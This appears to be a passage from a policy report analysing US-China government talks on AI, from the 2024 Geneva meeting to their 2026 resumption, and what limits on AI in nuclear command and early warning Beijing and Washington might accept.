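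## Why did the talks stop after 2024, and why did they resume?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold more until September 2026. Biden was president for the first eight months of this 28-month gap, so Trump's election cannot be the reason the talks stopped. The Trump administration's priorities and the 2025 trade war help explain why the gap lasted so long.

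### One round in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, the purpose was to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result because it was unclear what form the talks would take, and found the Chinese statement even vaguer. The short notice in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) did not mention risks. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the summit's other main agreements concerned fentanyl and contacts between the two militaries, and work on all three agreements was under way by May 2024.

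The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior technology official at the National Security Council, led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led China's delegation. It included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so the people responsible for nuclear forces were probably absent.

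The American delegation wanted to discuss how people might misuse AI, while the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss American export controls, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Both complaints appear in the official summaries. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson said the United States had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese summary mentions a "stern stance" on American restrictions. It also calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse.

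The choice of delegates made a technical discussion less likely. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Chinese team was led by diplomats who handle relations with the United States, rather than by the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. It concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans had sent specialists in technology and security. When they raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese officials treated it as theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan says in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Washington was already restricting their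 access to advanced AI chips.

American and Chinese officials had described the Geneva meeting as the first of several. A second round was scheduled, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), but it never took place, probably because Geneva gave neither side a reason to hurry. China had won no relief from export controls, the United States had not got the discussion of risks it wanted, and an American election was six months away.

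AI stayed on the agenda at a higher level. The Diplomat's *Navigating AI Competition* reports that Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed its risks that summer, but it also notes that diplomats had rarely made progress on an agreement to keep humans in the loop. Biden and Xi agreed on the single sentence of the Lima statement without a second round of technical talks, but they could hardly have defined human control that way.

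### China suspends the nuclear talks

The two governments discussed nuclear weapons in separate talks. On 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, they held their first formal arms control dialogue in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that China would "hold off" on another round. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

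*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists just over $1 billion in sales that the State Department had approved since the November dialogue: $300 million of military electronics in December 2023, another $75 million in February 2024, and $300 million of F-16 parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions in June. Congress had also provided $2 billion in April to help Taiwan buy weapons. Lin said China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that linking arms control to the arms sales made an arms race more likely.

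Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, doubts that Taiwan was the only reason and points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. The timing supports his view, because China already seemed reluctant before three of the four arms packages. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

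The suspension is a bad precedent for any agreement on AI in nuclear command, because Beijing stopped talks on nuclear risk over Taiwan, a dispute that was not about nuclear weapons. But while the dispute was enough to block a continuing negotiation, it did not prevent China from accepting a single shared principle in the Lima statement only four months later.

### Forecasts of a stall under Trump

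The most direct forecast came before the election, on 21 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Manoj Harjani warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks altogether, though he described this as a risk rather than the most likely outcome. He reasoned that both American parties wanted to limit China's AI capabilities and that Trump would probably be more aggressive about it than Biden. He also expected continued tension over export controls, which the Biden administration was reportedly thinking of extending from chips to AI software.

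Later forecasts were mostly about American AI policy, so readers had to infer what would happen to the talks. On 7 November 2024, two days after the election, Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Trump would radically cut back the government's work on best practices for the AI industry and concentrate on competing with China. Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024), published on 18 December, reported that some analysts expected a hands-off approach to regulation and stronger export controls. An administration with those priorities would have little to discuss with Beijing, because it would not be looking for common safety rules and would be tightening the controls that China most wanted removed. China-US Focus, a website published in Hong Kong, described an even gloomier view, that the talks had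 only ever been a performance.

Many people thought Trump might restart a broader dialogue on AI safety, according to Geopolitechs, and Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the talks. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* makes a comparison with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both knew how disastrous it would be. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, proposed official talks on military AI and a leaders' summit with AI on the agenda. It noted that Trump had expressed interest in visiting China within his first 100 days.

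### Trade war and truce

Trump took almost 16 months to make that visit, and until then the pessimists were right. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after the Geneva talks. The governments let the talks lapse more than they suspended them. Geopolitechs says the administration was lukewarm about a safety dialogue, and that the two governments' AI negotiations dealt mainly with chip exports and computing power.

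The trade war would have made technical talks on AI difficult to arrange in the spring of 2025, whatever Washington thought about safety. In April the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, calls this period the lowest point in the relationship in about half a century in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Harjani had named export controls as the likely source of friction, but by that spring the two governments were struggling to keep ordinary trade going.

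Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Both sides lowered tariffs and export restrictions for a year. AI came up only in general terms at that meeting, and more than six months passed before the two leaders agreed to any talks about it.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

On 6 May 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, and Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing a week later. Bessent then said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). They began about four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss AI, trade and investment. Bessent told reporters they had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

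China's commerce ministry described the same meeting as the first session of the dialogue, held as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That would explain why, a few days later, the White House promised a "next" exchange by November.

The trade truce probably made these talks possible. Trade officials now run them on both sides, and Fudan University's researchers, citing Reuters, explain that the trade teams had the most regular and stable channel between the two governments. The New York meeting was the trade teams' eighth round. Export controls, which had divided the delegations in Geneva, were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. By then Washington had made a concession on chips. Reuters reported during the Beijing summit that the Commerce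 Department had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says none had arrived by late May. But the truce had already lasted six months without any AI talks, so it does not explain why they resumed when they did.

The release of a new AI model explains the timing better. In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with powerful cyberattack abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that this release seems to have driven at least part of the momentum before the summit. Bessent's remarks support her view. During the summit, he told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" in capability and that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models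 away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected that the claims about Mythos were hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and keep them from China while Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks remained exposed. This danger was much more concrete than the runaway AI that the Americans had described in Geneva. Beijing's worry did not extend to AI in general, and in September the Foreign Ministry dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering".

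Fear of criminals and terrorists is a limited basis for an agreement on nuclear weapons, because a protocol against them mostly restricts other people, while a limit on AI in nuclear command would restrict the two militaries. Before the Beijing summit, *The Wall Street Journal* listed three topics under consideration: failures of advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by non-state groups using freely available models. Autonomous weapons are the closest of these to the nuclear question, but Bessent emphasised non-state actors. Researchers at Fudan University observe that this moved the discussion away from direct military competition and towards a threat both governments could accept as shared.

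Bessent gave another reason for the talks, saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". The Fudan researchers question the size of that lead. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Those votes are a poor measure of which country has the better hacking tools, so the American lead may well be larger in the capabilities that matter for security. But the lead cannot explain why the talks resumed when they did, because the United States was also ahead in 2024 and 2025, when no talks took place.

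Trump drew the opposite conclusion from America's lead in AI. After the Beijing summit he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. In September he was still reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim to be negotiating from strength is probably a defence of the talks at home, where some experts believe China uses such dialogues to buy time and catch up.

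Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing. Asia Times (2026) reports that they pointed in particular to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months earlier, so the partnerships cannot have been the cause. The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models fits the timing better, but state media had an interest in presenting the talks as a sign of American weakness.

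China's interest in technical exchange is harder to assess. According to Quartz, Reuters reported in July, citing anonymous sources, that Beijing wanted technical rather than political talks and would take a month to decide which ministries to send. That would be a change from 2024, when diplomats led the Chinese delegation, but a vice-premier and trade negotiators ended up representing China in New York. Beijing had also raised AI with Trump in October 2025, well before Mythos appeared. Chinese interest therefore helps explain why Beijing accepted the talks, but the change that led to them in May seems to have come mainly from Washington.

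Personnel changes may have contributed to the resumption, although they explain who led the talks better than why they took place. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, left that post in March 2026 and became an outside adviser. The Fudan researchers say this is part of the reason Bessent became the leading American voice on AI talks with China.

### How the forecasts turned out

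Harjani was right that AI talks under Trump were at risk. The gap between the inauguration and the New York meeting was exactly 20 months, longer than a new administration would need to settle in. The forecasters were also right that Trump would treat AI as a race. In July 2026, he was still saying that whoever won it was "probably going to win".

The 2024 forecasts were less accurate about safety policy. The Center for AI Policy had expected the administration to scale back work on best practices, but by May 2026 Bessent was proposing to develop "best practices for AI" with China. Two months later the administration was discussing voluntary safety standards for new models with American companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It had also recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models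 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The administration had seemed uninterested in AI safety, but it changed its behaviour once it saw the models as a security problem. The forecasts were reasonable given what their writers knew, but they underestimated how much new models might change official priorities.

The prediction of stronger export controls was partly right. Trump loosened the rules on the H200 chip but later tightened others. More importantly, rivalry over chips did not prevent talks on AI risks once the two governments kept the subjects separate.

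Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, was more sceptical in July 2026. He expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", and American pressure on China to become more obvious after the congressional elections in early November. His first prediction was close, since the September summit produced no binding limits. His second soon looked plausible too. According to The Straits Times, on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still discussed military AI in Shenzhen three days later.

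## What would China accept?

China turned down a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons at least twice before Xi agreed to one in Lima in November 2024. An American attempt to secure one failed at Woodside in November 2023, and in September 2024 China stayed out of a similar declaration that about 60 countries adopted in Seoul. Beijing has never explained the change, but the likely reasons help show what else it might accept.

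### Why Beijing changed its mind

Before the Woodside summit, newspapers reported that Biden and Xi would promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense before the outcome was known that the two sides "may not be there yet". Biden and Xi made no such promise, and didn't even set up formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

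Lawfare suggests that China refused because a joint pledge would have required nothing new of the United States, which had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop. It also says China may have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. The Diplomat likewise suggests that China saw the proposal as an attempt to coax it into matching an existing American promise, and adds that China may have held out for concessions because of the restrictions on AI chips.

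This may explain why China refused in 2023, but not why it agreed in 2024, when the American promise hadn't changed. Beijing doesn't seem to have won a concession on chips either. In Lima, Xi complained about the export controls and Biden defended them, according to Sullivan, who said he would urge the next administration to keep them.

A second explanation is that China gave up nothing by making the pledge, which is not binding and probably doesn't rule out anything China was planning. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes 2024) reports that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of nuclear weapons. They would therefore be unlikely to hand the launch decision to software. This would have been just as true a year earlier, but refusing had since become more awkward for a government that presents itself as the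 most restrained of the nuclear powers. By September 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had disclosed that China would not make the commitment, and Tarun Chhabra, one of the American negotiators in Geneva, had said that every country should.

The pledge might also have been a parting gesture to Biden. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China made its first such statement just as Biden was preparing to leave office. But he had little left to offer in return, and the agreement followed months of Chinese resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Sullivan did not deny it when a reporter suggested to him that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement in advance.

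Beijing may have had Trump in mind more than Biden. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) says that Xi met Biden "upon request", implying that the Americans had asked to meet. It also promises a smooth transition and says China is ready to work with the incoming government. A modest agreement on nuclear safety would have suited that message. The timing helps explain why the announcement came in Lima, but not why China accepted the content.

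The wording probably mattered more. The Seoul declaration called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. In APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Zhao says the Seoul declaration also included many other promises about military AI that China feared could limit its future options. He adds that Beijing may not have wanted to support an event run by an American ally or a proposition that Russia opposed, and may have worried that endorsing the principle would bring pressure to reveal how its nuclear command works. In Lima, China had to agree on only one sentence with the United States and did not have to disclose anything.

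This explanation fits the events of 2024 best, but it is less certain for 2023 because neither government has published what the Americans proposed at Woodside. If the Americans proposed the same narrow sentence then, the embarrassment of refusing it in public is the better explanation.

China also publicly accepted a broader principle in 2024. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs overview published a day after the Lima meeting, both presidents stressed a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing military AI. This point does not appear in the Chinese readout.

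### The warhead gap

Trump has sought a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals since his first term. China has always refused because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates of their size. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports SIPRI's latest figure for China, and *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu* (News.at, 2026) gives the American and Russian totals. A report on the same data by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal gives the figures for deployed warheads, meaning those already on missiles or with operational forces.

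| Country | All warheads, January 2026 | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | 34 |
| United States | 5,042 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 5,420 | 1,796 |

The United States has about eight times as many nuclear warheads as China in total, and about fifty times as many deployed. The totals slightly exaggerate the gap because they include retired weapons.

China is catching up with the United States and Russia, although slowly in the past year. It had about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. In its latest report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon also estimates a total in the low 600s and says production was slower than in earlier years, according to Arms Control Today. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country, News.at reports, presumably not counting retired weapons. But SIPRI thinks China could have as many intercontinental missiles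 as the United States or Russia by the end of the decade, which would weaken China's argument that its arsenal is too small for it to negotiate.

A treaty with equal limits would make little sense at present, because China could multiply its deployed force by 45 and still stay within the limits of New START, which expired in February 2026. A freeze at current levels would be worse for Beijing, because it would make the American advantage permanent. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025) says China will not consider reductions until the United States and Russia have reduced their larger arsenals, and concludes that reducing risks is a more realistic goal.

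A limit on AI avoids this problem because governments can apply the same rule to 620 warheads as to 5,000, and neither side has to give up a missile. But if Washington made the limit part of three-way talks on reducing arsenals, Beijing would probably reject it along with the rest of the talks. China accepted the dialogue on nuclear risks in the Shenzhen declaration, which did not mention reductions.

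### Secrecy and no first use

Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces China's distrust of arms control to its history as the weaker power. Wu (2025) argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in the journal International Security, that China puts building up its forces ahead of reassuring others and keeps those forces highly secret. The usual theory of arms control grew out of relations between two superpowers that each feared a surprise attack by the other, but China learned different lessons from its own history.

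Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, describes how many in Beijing came to believe that the superpowers write arms control rules once they have met their own needs. Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, before China had tested a weapon, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to draw it into a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The Soviet Union also threatened China in 1969. China signed a complete test ban in 1996, by which time the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45. The ban made it harder for China to improve the reliability and design of its warheads.

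Chinese officials would want to know whether an American proposal to limit military AI would restrict both countries or only the one that is behind, especially when Treasury Secretary Bessent says the United States is able to talk because it leads. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons would put neither country at a disadvantage, because neither wants to use AI that way. A ban on AI in early warning might hold China back, because it is still building its warning network, while the United States has had one for decades.

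Secrecy also protects a small force, because an attacker who doesn't know how many missiles there are, where they are or how they receive orders can't be sure of destroying them all. Beijing may therefore be willing to promise how it will behave while refusing to explain how its systems work. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) sees the influence of this tradition of secrecy in China's November 2025 white paper on arms control. Such secrecy would make any agreement hard to verify, and it also rules out some steps that need no inspectors, such as telling the Americans which tasks AI performs in China's warning system.

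China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It cites this pledge in its arms control white paper as proof that its arsenal is purely defensive, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. The pledge fits well with human control of nuclear weapons, because a country prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating can take hours or days to decide and has little need for a machine that decides in minutes.

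The fit is weaker if China intends to launch on warning. Doing so is arguably consistent with its no-first-use pledge, but if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. Beijing therefore has its own reason to care about false alarms. The pledge also gives Chinese negotiators an obvious demand, since they regularly urge other nuclear powers to make the same one. If China insisted on an American no-first-use pledge in return for a limit on AI, the talks would probably fail, because the United States has never been willing to make one.

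### Golden Dome and the July missile test

Golden Dome is the American missile defence system that Trump announced in January 2025. News.at reports an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In May 2025, China's Foreign Ministry urged Washington to abandon the plan, arguing that it would upset the strategic balance. Wu lists Golden Dome among the American projects that make Chinese strategists doubt whether their forces could still retaliate.

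A missile defence that could never stop a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Suppose, with invented figures, that China has 400 warheads able to reach the United States, that a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them and that the defence intercepts three quarters of the rest:

400 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 10 warheads arriving.

Now suppose that AI helps the attacker find mobile launchers, so that only 2.5 per cent of the warheads survive instead of 10:

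400 × 0.025 × 0.25 = 2.5 warheads arriving.

China could respond to Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, by building more missiles, hiding them better or launching them before an attack lands. Launching that early would leave China's leader only minutes to decide, and that is when using AI to detect attacks and advise on a response is most tempting. Golden Dome may therefore make Beijing less willing to limit those uses, even if it doesn't affect the principle that a human decides. Golden Dome also means that some of the AI that worries China most is outside nuclear command, in the software that finds launchers and guides interceptors, and Washington is unlikely to restrict either use.

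On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. *China conducts flight test of nuclear-capable missile in the Pacific* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as the first publicised test of its kind in nearly four decades. Taiwan identified the missile as a JL-2, which has a range of at least 8,000 kilometres. Experts quoted in *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (ABC News, 2026) thought the launch was a message, mainly to Washington, that China could still retaliate from the sea after losing its forces on land.

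China's navy called the launch a routine part of annual training and said it had informed "relevant countries" in advance, according to Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026). New Zealand said Pacific nations had received about two hours' notice. Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the United States had received any notice. The State Department called for a regular system for announcing long-range missile and space launches. China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it doesn't object to the practice in principle.

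The test matters for AI because warning software may misread a rare event like an unannounced missile rising from the ocean. A day's notice would probably do more to prevent a false alarm than any rule about the software. But a force that can survive at sea might eventually make Beijing less anxious about a first strike, and so less dependent on fast decisions. The test suggests that this force is improving, though China's handling of the test gives little sign that confidence has made it more open.

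### What is known about Chinese military AI

Official Chinese texts strongly support military AI but contain very little about nuclear command. In 2020 the Communist Party set a goal of speeding up "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI and related technologies into the armed forces, by 2027. In 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". According to *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang 2026), the 2025 white paper was China's first on arms control to include a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang expects China to take a more active part in arms control as a result. The white paper's tone towards Washington is less promising. In the introduction, China blames the decline of arms control on "a certain country", meaning the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's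 *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

It is unclear whether AI already helps to run Chinese nuclear warning or planning. In October 2025, RSIS found both governments opaque on the subject. Less is known about China because it is secretive about its forces, but the United States doesn't publish a list of such systems either.

American assessments are more detailed but harder to confirm. The Pentagon said in December 2024 that China was building early-warning sensors in space and on the ground that would let it launch on warning. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* argues that this gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the sensors' data. That is a reasonable inference about motives, but not evidence that China is using AI this way.

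Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, told a congressional commission in February 2024 that there was little public information about specific AI systems in service with the Chinese military. He cited a study of 343 equipment contracts that found interest in seven areas, including command and control, intelligence gathering and automatic target recognition. He expected AI in Chinese command to develop in stages, first for cyberattacks on an enemy's communications, then for planning and weapons control on the battlefield, and last for decisions by political leaders. He thought China would hesitate over the last stage because the technology was immature and the leadership wanted to keep control. AI has improved a great deal in the more than two years since his forecast, so immaturity is now a weaker reason to hesitate, but the leadership probably still wants to keep control.

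### Arguments among Chinese scholars

Chinese specialists disagree about AI in nuclear command much as American ones do. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies warned that using AI this way would increase the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Other Chinese writers share American worries about scarce training data, data corrupted by an enemy and faked recordings of leaders. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology fear that a fast AI-assisted cyberattack could paralyse nuclear systems before anyone knew who was responsible. They think this could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that launches on warning.

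These are good arguments for going beyond Lima, because human control of the final decision would not prevent any of these failures. Jiang also worries about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies tie nuclear forces to space, cyber and conventional forces, so that trouble in one domain spreads to the others.

The main argument against going further is that AI could be useful to China. Articles in Chinese journals suggest that it could improve early warning, as its American supporters also hope, and offer commanders a choice of responses. It could also help China's weaker forces in other ways. Some analysts want to use cheap underwater drones to follow America's 14 missile submarines (China has six). Others doubt that there could ever be enough drones to cover the ocean, or that drones could destroy hardened missile silos. If the doubters are right, AI threatens each side's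 forces less than many fear, and an agreement is less necessary.

Wu makes the broadest argument for change. He thinks China should stop seeing arms control mainly as a way for others to restrain it, and should accept that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding accidents. He calls this process "nuclear learning" and expects it to come from studying the Cold War, the war in Ukraine and China's own experience. In an earlier article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he urged Beijing to learn from the regular talks and greater openness of the American and Soviet governments.

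But Wu argues that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He therefore asks Washington to limit its offensive and defensive weapons and to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other, but the current administration is doing the opposite. He also warns against public pressure, noting that the first Trump administration tried to shame China into talks in 2020 and failed.

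Wu is making a recommendation, but Rust reads him as predicting that a larger arsenal will push China towards risk reduction. Rust thinks the opportunity may be opening. The Pentagon's latest report finds that Beijing still shows "no appetite" for arms control talks, though China's signature on the Shenzhen declaration slightly supports Rust's view. A larger arsenal could also make China less willing to reduce risks, if its leaders decide that their improved forces make concessions unnecessary.

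### Who would negotiate for China?

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry, who now run the AI talks, lack the authority to agree to a limit on nuclear command. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads civilian AI regulation, as The Diplomat notes, but it has no authority over weapons either.

The Foreign Ministry would probably lead for China. Its arms control department conducted the nuclear talks of November 2023, and Wang Yi discussed the subject with Sullivan. The Ministry of National Defence would also have to take part, although it mainly deals with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's forces and would have to approve any promise about warning systems or launch procedures. Such a promise would also require technical advice from the navy and the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles.

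Few of these officers have experience with such negotiations. Wu says that Rocket Force officers used to learn about them at Track 1.5 dialogues, where officials and outside experts meet informally, but the Pentagon stopped supporting those in 2019. Xi could still approve a short principle himself, as he did in Lima. Negotiating a detailed rule would require people who know the systems and are allowed to discuss them, but neither delegation to the AI talks is known to have included any yet.

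### Which limits fit Beijing's interests?

A limit on the launch decision suits China best. Beijing has already accepted the principle, and a ban on launching without a human order given at the time would match its leaders' wish to keep nuclear weapons under their own control. The main doubt is that a government afraid of losing its leadership in a surprise attack might want to keep the option of an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand, though there is no public evidence that China has one. Beijing would probably accept such a ban if it didn't have to open its command system to outsiders.

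A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command networks would address one of the clearest fears in Chinese military writing. It would also protect China, which has fewer forces to lose. However, Chinese war planning depends on disrupting the networks that connect American forces, and Stokes expects AI to help with that. Many of those networks also serve nuclear forces. China would therefore gain from a general promise to leave nuclear command alone, but a precise one might hurt it by protecting American systems it plans to attack in a conventional war. A precise promise would also require China to reveal which of its own networks are nuclear. China seems unlikely to accept more than a short declaration.

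It is harder to judge whether China would accept limits on AI launch recommendations. Tight political control is a reason to keep software from steering the leader's choice, but some Chinese analysts want AI to propose responses, and the military is interested in what its experts call a "command brain" for battlefield planning. Beijing has not said publicly how far AI advice should go. The Diplomat suggests bargaining over each step of nuclear command separately, so that the two countries could accept different restrictions. For example, the United States might promise full human control of its nuclear targeting in return for a Chinese promise of human control over the final decision. China has since made its promise without getting the American one, so its negotiators could reasonably ask for a US concession on targeting before accepting a limit on AI advice.

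A strict limit on AI in warning and assessment would suit Beijing least. China is building these systems now, AI could help it catch up, and even a rule requiring two independent sensors might reveal its progress. China could more easily accept a common testing standard. Perry World House points out that companies have already published some of their AI standards and testing practices, so an agreement could refer to those without exposing classified programmes. China could also notify the United States of its missile launches, as it does Russia, which would reduce the risk of a false alarm without revealing anything about its software.

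## What does America First mean for talks on AI and nuclear weapons?

Under its America First foreign policy, the Trump administration prefers direct deals between leaders and distrusts international bodies and rules. Trump and Xi could agree between themselves to limit AI in nuclear command, or a larger group could negotiate a limit that also covered Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 2025 the administration has opposed most multilateral efforts while restarting bilateral talks. It has not abandoned the American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, which predates Trump's second term.

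### What already commits Washington

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise is much broader than the Lima statement because it also covers warning and launch. But the Pentagon did not define "critical", so it could argue that the promise doesn't cover software that only sorts radar data.

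A later administration can replace the review with its own. It can also replace a framework on AI in national security that Biden's White House issued in October 2024, which forbade using AI to remove the human from these actions. Neither document needed a vote in Congress, and a president could withdraw either without one.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 is harder to undo than the review, because a president can't repeal a law alone. It protects the way crews check that an order is genuine and the need for human action to carry it out. However, it is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and doesn't cut off funding for a system that violates it. It also covers less than the review, because it leaves out the advice a president receives before deciding.

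Trump's officials kept the policy in their May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, so the administration does not seem to oppose the principle itself. Trump could repeat the Lima sentence to Xi without changing any American law or policy.

### The Pentagon's push for military AI

These commitments cover only nuclear weapons. For other uses, the Pentagon wants to adopt AI as fast as it can. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force, and in September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The name suggests a focus on drones and other conventional weapons rather than nuclear forces. That distinction may not reassure Beijing much, because AI-guided conventional weapons could also hunt its missile launchers.

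The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it leaves commanders a lot of discretion over what counts as "appropriate". If the two governments put in writing the Shenzhen understanding that humans must be involved in major military operations, Washington could probably claim that it already complied.

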